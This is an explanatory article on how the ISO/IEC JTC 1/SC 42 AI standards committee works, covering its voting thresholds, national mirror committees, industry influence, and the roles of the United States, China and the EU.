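# National mirror committees and one country, one vote in international AI standards

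## How SC 42 works and how countries vote

A technical standard is a document that sets out an agreed way of doing something, such as defining a term, testing a property or managing a risk. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The main international committee for artificial intelligence standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). Its standards include ISO/IEC 22989, which defines the field's basic terms, and ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation should manage its AI systems.

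SC 42 is Subcommittee 42 of Joint Technical Committee 1 (JTC 1), which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run together. The IEC handles electrical and electronic engineering, ISO handles other fields, and JTC 1 handles information technology because it concerns both. JTC 1 has more than 500 standards in development, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Strategic Business Plan* (2025). SC 42 dates from 2017 and, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), held its first meeting in April 2018.

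SC 42's members are countries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) explains that each state can nominate one body, public or private, to ISO. Such a body, like ANSI for the United States or SAC for China, is called a National Body. It can join SC 42 as a participating member (P-member), which must vote and contribute to meetings, or as an observing member (O-member), which receives the documents and may comment and attend meetings but has no vote on the committee's internal business.

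According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), the committee had 49 P-members and 26 O-members in September 2025, about 15% more countries than a year before. In December 2020 it had 31 P-members and 16 O-members, according to an archived copy of ISO's committee page. More than a third of the countries now taking part are developing countries. The plan also reports more than 800 experts, 40 published documents and 61 projects under way.

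### Who may vote

The voting rules are in the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*, which ISO/IEC (2026) reissued in a 21st edition. This edition replaces JTC 1's own supplement and the separate ISO and IEC supplements, so a single set of procedures now covers all the technical work. Older guides can be out of date on the details. An ISO leaflet on voting, for instance, gives a simple majority for accepting new proposals and two months for the final ballot, but the current figures are two-thirds and six weeks.

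In joint committees and their subcommittees, each country has one vote, so Luxembourg's counts for as much as China's. Some countries have different bodies in ISO and the IEC. If both want to take part, one must coordinate the country's comments and votes, and the two send a single delegation. Each National Body chooses how to form its country's position and usually works through a national mirror committee.

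A simple majority of the P-members voting decides a question, unless a particular rule requires a larger one. Abstentions do not count towards the total, and no country can vote by proxy for another. The chair has no vote, and a tie leads to more discussion.

Every National Body may vote in the two ballots that turn a draft into an International Standard, including O-members and countries that have never joined SC 42. (In ISO this means full member bodies only.) P-members must vote in them, and ISO and the IEC enforce that duty fairly strictly, at least on paper. If a P-member misses a ballot on a proposal, an enquiry draft or a final draft, the secretariat, meaning the National Body that administers the committee, has to report it. The country then gets a reminder and automatically becomes an O-member unless it gives a satisfactory answer within four weeks. The same procedure applies to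 a P-member that skips two committee meetings in a row and has no experts in the work. Even if it replies, that country becomes an O-member if its inactivity lasts through the next plenary, or at least six months. A demoted country can ask for its old status back after 12 months, and ISO or the IEC must grant the request.

Abstaining satisfies the duty to vote, and the ISO/IEC Directives encourage a National Body to abstain when it has no national consensus or no expert input on the subject. A country with few AI specialists can therefore remain a P-member for years without voting for or against a draft, as long as it returns its ballots and either keeps attending meetings or has an expert taking part in the work. SC 42 has 49 P-members, so at most 49 countries have a view on a given draft, and the real number may be much lower.

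### From proposal to committee draft

A new standard starts as a proposal. National Bodies can submit one, and so can the committee's own secretariat, other committees, the top management of ISO or the IEC, and certain outside organisations in liaison with SC 42. The P-members then vote by correspondence, normally over 12 weeks. Acceptance takes two things:

- two-thirds of the P-members voting must approve;
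- at least five P-members must commit experts to the project (four in committees with 16 or fewer P-members, which SC 42 long ago outgrew).

A country's offer of experts counts only if the country also voted yes. A country that votes no must give a reason or its vote is not counted, but the secretariat is not allowed to judge whether the reason is good. If a proposal wins the required two-thirds majority but too few experts are offered, the proposer can ask for another four-week ballot to find more.

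The second requirement keeps a large majority from approving work that hardly anyone intends to do. It also means that a few willing countries are enough to staff a project once the rest have approved it.

Drafting then moves to a working group. SC 42 has five of its own, covering foundational standards, data, trustworthiness, applications and computational methods, and shares a larger number with other committees. P-members appoint the experts, who sit in a personal capacity rather than as representatives of their countries, and the group works by consensus. Liaison organisations can appoint people too. ISO's committee page lists 26 with rights across the whole committee, including the OECD, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation, and three more that take part only in a particular working group. These organisations cannot vote, but they can argue, comment and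 help to write the text.

When the working group agrees on a text, it goes to all P- and O-members as a committee draft. They have at least eight weeks to comment, and the committee must respond to every comment. This stage is the main opportunity for countries to change the substance, and it may take several rounds. The chair can skip it once the project's leaders have consulted the working group, although the Directives advise against this where it could compromise consensus or quality.

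### Consensus, and who decides that it exists

A committee draft advances when the P-members reach consensus, which ISO/IEC define as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus does not require unanimity, but the process must try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments.

That definition contains no number, so someone has to judge whether the objectors make up an important part of the interests concerned and whether their point is substantial. Counting the countries that object would not settle either question. The Directives give the job to the chair, in consultation with the committee manager and, if necessary, the project leader. The committee's leadership also decides case by case whose interests are "concerned". If the chair is in doubt about a revised draft, a two-thirds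 vote of the P-members voting can be enough to move it forward.

Opposition counts as sustained only if the objectors stated their view at a minuted meeting and maintained it, they represent an important part of the interests concerned, and their view is incompatible with the committee's consensus. If the leadership finds that an objection doesn't meet these conditions, it records the objection and carries on. If the objection does meet them, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve it but doesn't have to succeed. Under the Directives, sustained opposition is not a right of veto, which would let any sufficiently important interest block a text indefinitely.

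This gives the chair, who has no vote, a good deal of discretion, with some limits. If two P-members disagree with a plan to send a draft onward, the committee has to discuss the draft at a meeting. The chair must also act in a purely international capacity and cannot serve as a national delegate on the same committee. A stronger check is that the consensus test applies only until the formal ballots, which are decided by counting countries' votes, whether or not there is sustained opposition.

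### The enquiry draft and the final draft

The first of these ballots is on the enquiry draft, which ISO calls a DIS. It goes to all National Bodies for 12 weeks. A country can vote yes, vote no or abstain, but it cannot make a yes vote conditional on changes. If it finds the text unacceptable, it has to vote no and submit technical comments explaining why.

The draft passes if it meets both of these tests:

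1. at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour;
2. no more than a quarter of all votes cast, by P-members and everyone else, are against.

Both calculations exclude abstentions and negative votes without technical comments. If a country's comments are not clearly technical, the committee manager must contact the country within two weeks. If they cannot agree, the matter goes to the technical management board, the body that oversees committees in each of the two organisations.

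A draft that passes and needs no technical changes can go straight to publication. If it needs changes, the committee usually revises it and issues a final draft, or FDIS, for a six-week vote of all National Bodies under the same two tests. The committee may instead put the revised enquiry draft to one more ballot, lasting eight weeks. Nobody can make technical changes at the final-draft stage. Comments go on file for the next revision, so a country that waits until then to raise its main objection can only vote against the entire document.

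The default voting and comment periods, from proposal to final draft, total 38 weeks. Drafting takes up most of the remaining time. A project that has not reached the final-draft stage within 36 months is automatically cancelled unless it receives a single extension of up to a year.

### A worked ballot

The table shows the result of a hypothetical enquiry ballot in a committee the size of SC 42. In the first row, 30 of the 49 P-members vote yes, 12 vote no and 7 abstain. Among countries that are not P-members, 10 vote yes and 3 vote no. The other rows change the assumptions.

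| Ballot | P-members, yes–no | P-member votes in favour (at least 66.7%) | All votes, yes–no | All votes against (at most 25%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As cast | 30–12 | 71.4% | 40–15 | 27.3% | Fails |
| Two P-member negatives lack technical comments | 30–10 | 75.0% | 40–13 | 24.5% | Passes |
| All 49 P-members vote, nobody else does, 13 against | 36–13 | 73.5% | 36–13 | 26.5% | Fails |
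| The same, 12 against | 37–12 | 75.5% | 37–12 | 24.5% | Passes |

As cast, the draft passes the first test (30 of 42) and fails the second (15 of 55). If two of the P-members voting no sent in no technical comments, their votes are not counted, the totals become 30 of 40 and 13 of 53, and the draft passes. Removing only one negative vote would not be enough, since 14 of 54 is still 25.9%. Whether a draft international standard passes can therefore depend on whether a national committee has found the time to write down its technical reasons.

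The last two rows show the size of a blocking minority. If all 49 P-members vote and no one else does, it takes 13 negative votes to block a standard. The two-thirds test alone would require 17. The lower number comes from the rule that no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative, which is the stricter test when few non-P-members vote.

Votes from countries outside the P-membership can raise or lower the number of P-members needed to block a draft. Each yes from such a country enlarges the total, so opponents need more negatives to exceed a quarter of it. Once there are 15 such votes, the opponents among the P-members need 17. Further yes votes from outside don't raise that number, because 17 negatives from P-members already block the draft under the first test. If all 49 P-members voted yes, 17 negatives from countries that had taken no part in the committee's work would still block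 it (17 of 66 is 25.8%).

Abstentions can also help block a draft, because they reduce the number of votes counted. If 7 of the 49 P-members abstain and no outsiders vote, 11 negatives are enough to block. In the original ballot, five of the seven abstainers could have saved the draft by voting yes, since 15 negatives out of 60 is exactly a quarter, which the rule allows.

### Technical specifications and technical reports

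SC 42 also publishes documents that rank below an International Standard and are easier to approve. A technical specification can contain requirements, and a committee may choose one when the subject is still developing. It needs approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting. A technical report is informative and cannot contain requirements or recommendations. It needs approval from a simple majority of the P-members voting. Both go through an eight-week ballot, and neither is subject to the rule that no more than a quarter of all votes can be negative.

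With all 49 P-members voting, it takes 13 negative votes to block a standard, 17 to block a technical specification and 25 to block a technical report. The failed ballot in the example, with 71.4% of P-members in favour, would have passed as a technical specification. When an enquiry draft fails, ISO/IEC allow a revised text to be recirculated as a draft technical specification, and a committee whose final draft fails may also decide to publish a specification. A minority large enough to block a standard may therefore see much the same content published a little later as a technical specification. A specification has less standing than a standard, however, and competing specifications on the same subject can coexist. A committee that later wants to turn one into a full standard needs another two-thirds vote of the P-members to begin, and the text must then pass the ordinary ballots.

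### How often countries disagree

Thresholds matter most when votes are close, and the public record of one SC 42 meeting suggests that open disagreement is limited. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) contains 34 resolutions from the October 2024 meeting in Versailles. All 34 passed, 21 of them unanimously, 4 with abstentions but no objections, and 9 with at least one objection.

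The unanimous resolutions mostly deal with administrative matters, such as appointing working group leaders and document editors, setting up links with other committees, and adjusting a title or a date. Disagreement centred on new work. Of six requests to open a ballot on a new project, five met objections. The most contested was a proposed standard on the quality of data that generative AI produces. Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States objected to it, and Austria, Brazil, Luxembourg and Switzerland abstained. The United Kingdom objected to six resolutions at the meeting and the United States to four. The proposed editors of the five contested projects came from India (three), China and South Korea. The record gives no reasons for the objections, so it would be rash to infer a geopolitical pattern. The objectors may have thought that the committee had too many projects,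 or that these ones were not ready.

The unanimity figure is not a reliable measure of agreement on content. The plenary was voting on whether to start ballots, which were held later by correspondence. The system also settles disputes in working groups and comment rounds, so much of the conflict is over before a vote. Still, four objections are far fewer than the number needed to defeat a proposal in a committee this large. By September 2025, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 listed output data quality for generative AI among its new areas of work.

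### Appeals

A country that believes a decision was wrong can appeal within eight weeks. An appeal against SC 42 goes first to its parent, JTC 1, then to the technical management board, and last to the governing council or board of the organisation, whose ruling is final. Only National Bodies can appeal, so a company, liaison organisation or individual expert with a grievance needs a National Body to take up the case.

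Under clause 6 of the ISO/IEC Directives, a P-member that appeals must argue that the committee broke the rules, or that its action or failure to act was against the interests of international trade or of public concerns such as safety, health or the environment. Losing a vote is not sufficient grounds. The bar is higher for appeals about proposals and drafts, which must raise a question of principle or concern a draft whose contents threaten the reputation of ISO or the IEC. Work on the document continues during an appeal, up to and including the final ballot, so a country may vote on a text while its appeal against that text is pending.

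## National mirror committees and the influence of industry

A country's mirror committee is the national group that follows SC 42's work, agrees the country's position for votes and proposes its experts. Its members usually come from companies, government agencies, universities and associations. In the United States, a mirror committee is called a technical advisory group, and the one for SC 42 is INCITS/Artificial Intelligence. It is part of the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), which ANSI has accredited to develop standards.

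### One ballot, step by step

INCITS's *Organization, Policies and Procedures* (2021) gives enough detail to follow an enquiry draft through the US system:

1. ANSI receives the draft and passes it to the INCITS secretariat, which sends it to INCITS/Artificial Intelligence.
2. Members comment on the text. The committee must also consider comments from other US advisory groups and try to resolve any differences.
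3. The committee votes on a recommended US position, at a meeting or in a 14-day letter ballot. The position needs two-thirds.
4. The recommendation goes to the INCITS Executive Board, along with any unresolved comments. The Board votes, and again the position needs two-thirds.
5. ANSI submits the US vote and comments.

Committee drafts skip the fourth step. At the final-draft stage, if the US position has not changed in substance, the committee's chair can resubmit it to the Board without another committee vote. INCITS took comments on a revision of these procedures until January 2026, so some details may have changed.

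ANSI's *International Procedures* (2025) adds guidelines on how to vote. Under these, the US committee should normally vote no on an international draft that conflicts with a US standard it wants to keep, or abstain if the draft is the best agreement available. Domestic projects can therefore affect later international votes. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes one such project, an INCITS framework for managing risks from the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. If the framework becomes a US standard and SC 42 later takes up the same subject, the US committee will already have a reason to oppose a draft that differs from it.

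### What ISO expects of a mirror committee

Under the ISO/IEC Directives, each National Body must take account of all the interests concerned at national level when it forms its technical position. In its guidance for national standards bodies, *Engaging stakeholders and building consensus*, ISO spells out what that should involve:

- The committee should include organisations from across the groups with a legitimate interest, and the National Body should have procedures to stop any one group from dominating.
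- All members should have equal rights and equal access to information. Fees should be reasonable, and ISO encourages waivers.
- The committee should decide by consensus, or the country should abstain.
- If only one or a few organisations in a country care about the subject, the country should normally be an O-member. It can still become a P-member if those few are all the relevant stakeholders it has.

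This is only guidance, and a country does not need to have a mirror committee. If one National Body doubts that another's position reflects a consensus, ISO tells it to raise the matter with that body directly and does not offer to audit the process.

ISO also surveyed its roughly 100 full members, of which 41 replied. Forty had a procedure for setting up mirror committees, but few described specific procedures for balancing the membership. Most decided by consensus. Some held a numerical vote when consensus was in doubt, and in some cases a senior member of the National Body's staff made the final decision. Countries' votes in SC 42 can therefore reflect very different levels of national consultation, although they all count equally.

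### Delegates and experts

Mirror committees send people to SC 42 as delegates or experts. Delegates attend its plenary meetings and speak for their country. ISO expects all members of a delegation to argue for the agreed national position, and INCITS requires its delegates to support official US positions at plenaries. Experts help draft texts in working groups, acting in a personal capacity.

According to INCITS, working groups have no national delegations, and a US expert can submit a text there without review by the mirror committee if the text is labeled "Individual Expert Contribution". Experts don't have to come from voting members of the committee, and someone from outside it can serve for up to six months.

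The roles of expert and national delegate aren't completely separate. ISO wants experts to know their country's position, report back regularly and avoid undermining an agreed national view. The same person can also hold both roles, and can cast an employer's vote at home. An engineer at a large company might help to write a clause as an expert, vote for it in the mirror committee and then defend it at the plenary as a delegate. The formal ballot is a check on the drafting, but the people who wrote the text may also be the ones voting on it.

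### The United States

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association of technology companies, administers INCITS. Any organisation based in the United States, including the US branch of a foreign company, can join a technical committee if it has a direct interest and pays the fee. Government agencies also pay. In June 2026 NIST (2026), the US standards agency, gave notice that it would buy a one-year membership from ITI covering the Executive Board and several committees, including the one on AI. An organisation that can't afford the fee can apply for a waiver, and the president of ITI decides on the application in confidence.

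Each organisation has one vote, however many people it sends. The Department of Defense can have up to four votes, for separate parts of the department. Consultants who want a vote must declare that no voting organisation is paying for their participation. A newcomer has no vote at its first meeting and gets one when it attends either of the next two. Members that keep missing meetings or ballots lose their vote.

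ANSI prohibits any single interest from dominating standards development, but nobody has to test for dominance unless an interested party complains in writing. Traditionally, ANSI's criterion for balance is that no interest category holds a majority, or more than a third for safety standards. INCITS sorts its Executive Board members into 11 categories. Makers of hardware, makers of software and makers of both have separate categories, as do distributors, service providers and consultants. A board made up entirely of technology companies could therefore meet the numerical test. However, ANSI forbids creating categories to get around the balance requirement, and INCITS must look for more members if the balance is poor.

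INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* page listed 42 participants in April 2024:

| Type of participant | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and consultancies | 27 | 64% |
| Federal agencies | 5 | 12% |
| Universities and research institutes | 4 | 10% |
| Standards, testing and trade bodies | 3 | 7% |
| Individuals | 2 | 5% |
| Other non-profits | 1 | 2% |

The classification involves some judgement. It counts Kaiser Permanente, a healthcare provider, as a company, and two entries that consist only of a surname as individuals. The only other non-profit is the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports work on catastrophic risks. The list includes no consumer organisation, trade union or civil rights group. It may be incomplete, because Google is missing even though one of its employees was vice chair by November 2025.

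If all 42 had a vote and used it, a US position would need 28 votes, one more than the companies would have. Acting together, the companies could block any position and would need only one ally to pass one. But they may not act together, since the list ranges from Microsoft and Nvidia to John Deere and Visa, which probably have quite different reasons for caring about AI standards. It also includes Nokia, Hitachi and Futurewei, a subsidiary of Huawei, so foreign-owned firms help shape the US position.

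Companies also hold the leading positions. INCITS's *AI* page listed a chair from the firm CertientAI, a vice chair from Google, a secretary from Accenture and an international representative from Microsoft. The Executive Board makes the final decision on US votes on enquiry and final drafts. Its chair comes from Microsoft and its vice chair from Amazon Web Services, according to INCITS's *EB* page.

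### Britain, France, the Netherlands and Ireland

The picture is similar in several European countries. *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025 by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, includes counts from three national AI committees that publish their membership lists.

| Country (National Body) | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
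|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (BSI), 89 members | More than half | About 20% | 2 members |
| France (AFNOR) | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| Netherlands, 52 members | 30 members (58%) | Not given | Fewer organisations than there are branches of Philips |

A quarter of the British committee comes from large corporations or multinationals. Amazon, Huawei, IBM and Microsoft take part in both the British and the French committees. A small firm can usually afford to follow the work in only one country, while a multinational can join the mirror committee wherever it has an office. Under one country, one vote, a large country can't outvote a small one, but a company can still argue the same point in several countries before they vote.

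In Ireland, a Microsoft employee led the national delegation to the European AI committee, and Microsoft co-hosted one of that committee's plenaries at its Dublin office in February 2024. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Microsoft staff regularly led at least three national delegations. It points out that a head of delegation has to present the position agreed at home and can't change it alone. The influence is less direct, and comes from having the time to prepare, speak often and learn the procedure.

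Membership lists are a poor guide to who does the work. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people follow the work and at most five write the standards. If most of those writers come from large firms, industry's share of the drafting is much higher than its share of the seats.

### The count of the European committee

The most detailed public count of participants in AI standards covers JTC 21, the European committee writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. JTC 21 is separate from SC 42, although many corporate experts work in both. JTC 21 doesn't publish its participants, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee or whom others described as taking part, and added a few more from sources such as conference profiles.

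The study found 143 people, of whom 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%. Academia and think tanks accounted for 23 (16%) and civil society for 13 (9%). More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for US ones. Most European companies had one person each, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees in the group.

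These figures are rough because the 143 names cover only part of the committee, which the European Commission said had more than 200 experts, and Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm every membership. Consultants may also be overrepresented, since a consultant looking for clients has more reason than a civil servant to advertise a committee seat on LinkedIn, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who reports taking part. If the committee had exactly 200 experts and all 143 names were correct, the share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39% to 68%.

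The Commission did not dispute the general finding. It replied that industry "still represents the majority of participants", and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. It added that civil society was clearly better represented than in standards for other safety laws. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, agreed that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profits, even when non-profits use everything they have.

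No comparable count exists for SC 42. People active in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry dominates SC 42 even more heavily, and several of its working groups had leaders from companies such as Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia. The best figures for ISO as a whole come from a 2004 study, which found that industry and consultants made up half of the participants and NGOs 3%. The study is weak evidence about SC 42, which was founded 13 years later, but its findings are consistent with the national lists.

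### Expertise and cost

Defenders of industry's role usually argue that companies know how AI systems work and pay for most of the effort. A standard that ignores how developers build and test their systems is likely to be unusable, and much of the relevant experience exists only inside companies. Standards bodies typically don't pay experts for their time or travel, so many projects would probably stall if companies stopped sending people.

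The argument from expertise is stronger for technical questions than for questions about acceptable risk. Engineers at an AI company can judge whether a test is reliable, but they have no special knowledge of how much error is acceptable in a system that screens job applicants, and the applicants may know more about its effects. The treatment of risk in ISO/IEC 42001 shows what a committee can leave out. The Commission objected that the standard covers risk to the organisation, while the AI Act is concerned with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to one expert who worked in both committees, nobody in SC 42 challenged that approach until it came up in JTC 21. Industry's dominance may not have caused this gap, because management standards normally cover risk to the organisation, but a committee with more consumer or labour representatives would have been more likely to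 notice it.

The cost of taking part explains who attends, but it is a poor reason to give them more influence, because it also keeps others out. The largest expense is probably staff time. ANSI's *Additional Assessment Fees* lists a charge of $575 per P-membership for the organisation that runs a US mirror committee, which is trivial next to the salary of someone who follows a committee full-time. Waiving fees therefore won't do much for a small charity that has nobody to send, but paying for its staff might help.

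### Liaison organisations

Groups that can't get into enough mirror committees can take part internationally through a liaison organisation, such as Consumers International or the European Trade Union Confederation. These organisations can comment but not vote, so to affect a ballot they have to persuade National Bodies, which means working through the same mirror committees where companies are strongest.

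EU law recognises four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers in European standardisation. The EU funds them, but they have no vote. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation described combining feedback and attending meetings as a full-time job, and another non-profit expert waited nine months to get access to documents. Civil society participants nevertheless told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the drafts. That is plausible, because working groups look for consensus and a well-prepared objection can change a text without a vote. But the four organisations' European status doesn't automatically admit them to ISO and IEC committees, and covering both levels would take twice the resources.

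Liaison status is open to industry associations as well as public-interest groups. JTC 1 (2026) lists Ecma International, an industry association that writes technology standards, among the liaison organisations and other outside submitters for its May 2026 plenary. Some liaison organisations can also use the fast-track procedure to submit an existing standard directly for approval as an International Standard, which is a more important power than commenting.

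### Office Open XML

Ecma used that procedure for Office Open XML, the Microsoft document format behind .docx files, in the best-known case of companies trying to influence national votes in JTC 1. Ecma adopted the format as a standard in December 2006 and submitted the text of about 6,000 pages to JTC 1. A rival format, OpenDocument, was already an International Standard. Microsoft lobbied hard for the format's approval, and IBM, which backed OpenDocument, lobbied against it.

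The most notorious case was in Sweden, where more than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the national committee shortly before its vote in August 2007 and swung it in favour. Microsoft admitted that an employee had offered partners marketing support for taking part, and said this broke company policy. The Swedish institute annulled the vote because one participant had voted more than once, and Sweden abstained. Around the same time, about 11 countries became P-members of JTC 1, and most of them voted yes.

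The draft still failed in September 2007. JTC 1 held a five-day meeting on the comments in February 2008 and settled most of the roughly 1,000 proposed responses in a written vote, without discussing them individually. National Bodies then had 30 days to change their votes, and enough did for the draft to pass.

| Count | P-members, yes–no | P-member votes in favour | All votes, yes–no | All votes against | Result |
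|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2007 | 17–15 | 53.1% | 51–18 | 26.1% | Failed |
| March 2008 | 24–8 | 75.0% | 61–10 | 14.1% | Passed |

Both tests were the same as today's. The countries that became P-members late probably did not decide the outcome by themselves, because the draft would have failed without them only if they had cast at least nine of the 24 yes votes. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, but the management boards of ISO and the IEC rejected the appeals in August 2008. ISO and the IEC published the standard that November.

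A draft that needs technical changes now normally returns to all National Bodies as a revised text. In March 2008, they had to reconsider their votes without a complete revised version. A country that became a P-member for one ballot and then stopped taking part would now lose that status, but only after casting the vote it had joined for.

Other weaknesses remain. According to ANSI, an ISO member body can still change its status in a committee at any time. ISO wants a country to have a mirror committee or an equivalent process before it becomes a P-member, but leaves it to National Bodies to question one another's procedures. Joining a national committee late is also still easy in most places, as 40 of the 41 bodies in ISO's survey accepted new members at any time. The INCITS rule that newcomers can't vote at their first meeting would have stopped companies from arriving and voting on the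 same day, as they did in Sweden, but companies could still vote if they started attending one meeting earlier.

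## The United States, China and the European Union in SC 42

Every country has one vote in SC 42, but only a few can hold office at a time, and some send many more experts than others. Common claims about dominance are that the United States leads the committee through the offices it holds, that China is capturing the standards system, and that EU countries vote as a bloc.

The table shows the 19 posts that ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 listed in September 2025, including those in joint groups that SC 42 runs with other committees.

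| Country | Posts | Role |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 | Committee chair, committee manager, head of the data group, co-head of the joint group on finance |
| Ireland | 4 | Heads of the foundational standards and trustworthiness groups, secretary of the latter, co-head of the joint group on finance |
| Japan | 3 | Head and secretary of the applications group, head of the joint group on health |
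| United Kingdom | 2 | Co-heads of the joint group on testing |
| China | 1 | Head of the computational methods group |
| Australia, France, Italy, South Africa, Switzerland | 1 each | Heads or co-heads of other joint groups |

### The American offices

ANSI has held SC 42's secretariat since the beginning, and an American, Wael William Diab, has always been the chair. ANSI also runs the secretariat of JTC 1, which approves SC 42's chair.

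Much of a secretariat's work is clerical, but some of it involves choices. Under ISO/IEC rules, the secretariat sets meeting agendas, prepares drafts, arranges how the committee deals with comments, and helps set priorities and deadlines. It can propose cancelling a project that is very late or has little support. It also nominates the chair, who runs the meetings, is responsible for the business plan and judges whether there is consensus.

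The secretariat, like the chair, must set aside any national position. This is awkward for ANSI because it also submits the US vote, although others decide what that vote is. Neutrality is hard to enforce in small matters, such as the order of an agenda. In serious cases, any National Body can complain to JTC 1 that a secretariat persistently fails in its responsibilities, and a simple majority of JTC 1's P-members voting can take the secretariat away.

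Holding offices in SC 42 doesn't seem to let the United States decide what the committee works on. At the October 2024 plenary, the US delegation objected to four resolutions, and all four passed. Americans didn't dominate the early editing either. ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists no Americans among the editors whom SC 42 reappointed for 11 documents in October 2020. British editors had four of the documents, German and French editors two each, and editors from China, India and Japan one each. Still, a secretariat could influence timing or wording in ways that neither of these records would show.

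### Choosing the next chair

Nobody may chair the same committee for more than nine years, with a first term of up to six years and extensions of up to three. ISO lists Diab's term as running to the end of 2027. JTC 1 appointed him in 2017, when it proposed the committee, and SC 42 first met in April 2018, so he will have served more than nine years counting from either date. ISO does not explain this on its committee page. He may have an exemption, or the limit may not apply to all of his early service.

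The search for the next chair should start around the end of 2026. Twelve months before a chair's term ends, the office of the chief executive asks the secretariat whether it will nominate someone new or propose an extension. ANSI can nominate another American, although ISO/IEC encourage secretariats to consider candidates from other countries. If ANSI has no candidate, it may issue a 12-week call for nominations.

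The nominee then needs approval from two-thirds of the JTC 1 P-members that vote. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) listed 25 P-members for its May 2026 plenary, 10 of them EU countries. If only those 25 voted, 9 negative votes would reject a nominee, so the EU countries could jointly block a chair nominated by the United States.

### US policy since 2025

The US government wants to make more use of the country's position in standards bodies. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs the State and Commerce Departments to use that position to promote approaches that favour innovation and reflect American values, and to counter authoritarian influence. The plan also criticises Chinese companies' attempts to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

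This is more of a change in tone than in direction, since the Biden administration's 2023 standards strategy also aimed for standards that reflected American values. *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has slowed or withdrawn from some international AI initiatives, but that the United States remains committed to standards work through ANSI and NIST.

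It is unclear how much the plan can change in SC 42. ANSI is a private organisation and has to be neutral as secretariat. Federal agencies can argue for the administration's position in the US mirror committee, but companies far outnumber them there.

### Is China capturing the system?

China's National Body, SAC, is part of the State Administration for Market Regulation, which reports to the country's cabinet. The Chinese state has offered companies tax credits or subsidies based on how many experts they send to standards bodies or how many proposals they submit. Critics fear that China is using its growing presence to write its industrial interests and authoritarian values into international standards.

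The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) gives figures on that presence. The centre, an Australian think tank, compiled them from more than two decades of annual reports, archived web pages and institutional data. Its leadership count covers secretariats and working group heads in ISO, but only secretariats in the IEC.

| Measure | China then | China later | Comparison |
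|---|---|---|---|
| ISO leadership posts | 21 (1998) | 373 (2023) | Third-largest share of any country |
| IEC secretariats | 6 (2012) | 15 (2024) | Germany 38, United States 27 |
| ISO committees joined as P-member | 465 (2005) | 763 (2024) | More than any major Western country |

Between 2019 and 2022, China overtook Japan, France and the United Kingdom in the number of ISO leadership posts it held. The number held by the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom has fallen since about 2015. But OECD countries together still held 84% of these posts in 2023, and non-OECD countries other than China held 4.5%, leaving about 11.5% for China.

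The centre then compared leadership posts with patents in force and with scientific and engineering articles. By both measures, China had fewer posts than its output would suggest, while European countries, especially Germany, had more. The centre concluded that China's rise mostly reflects its economic growth and innovation, and that capture was not yet apparent but might become so.

Chinese subsidies and other state policies may inflate the number of patents and articles, which would make China look more underrepresented in this comparison than it is. A country could also hold a proportionate share of posts and still misuse them. However, the data do show that a large increase in Chinese posts isn't by itself a sign of capture.

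The US Congress ordered a study of Chinese influence on emerging technology standards, for which NIST and the Commerce Department surveyed American industry. Respondents considered the rules and safeguards of ISO and the IEC largely robust, and the study found that effective influence by participants backed by the Chinese state had increased only minimally. American companies had good reason to report any problems, so this is fairly strong evidence for the period up to 2022.

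The same study raised greater concerns about the telecommunication standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), where participants complained of dozens of low-quality proposals. Separate research cited by the United States Studies Centre found that Chinese companies' share of annual contributions there rose from 4% in 2002 to 55% in 2021. Payments for each proposal could encourage similar behaviour in SC 42, but a proposal there must first win a vote of the P-members, so subsidies can easily increase the number of proposals without adding many more standards.

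### China's role in SC 42

China's position in SC 42 is weaker than readers might infer from the centre's figures, which cover ISO and the IEC as a whole. China has only one of the 19 posts. Its experts have led the computational methods group since SC 42 set it up in 2019. The group's projects include measuring how well AI systems perform tasks, the efficiency of model training, and lightweight models, and it may take up artificial general intelligence in five years or more. China used to have more offices in the committee. It once also led an early study group and supplied the secretary of the applications group, a post that Japan now has.

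Neither votes nor the number of proposals from each country is public, so outsiders can't calculate China's share of SC 42's new work. Of the five contested projects at the October 2024 plenary, one had a proposed Chinese editor. Counting formal posts also leaves out the influence of Chinese companies that sit on other countries' mirror committees, as Huawei does in Britain and France. Even so, the available evidence fits poorly with the claim that China has captured SC 42.

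China wants a larger role. Its 2021 national standards strategy aimed to bring 85% of domestic standards into line with international ones, but left unclear whether China would do this by exporting its own standards or adopting standards written elsewhere. In July 2024 the industry ministry and three other agencies set targets for China to have more than 50 new national and industry AI standards by 2026 and to have taken part in writing more than 20 international ones. The target for international standards would be easy to meet if sending one expert counts as taking part. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, released in July 2025, also supports developing AI standards through ISO, the IEC and the ITU.

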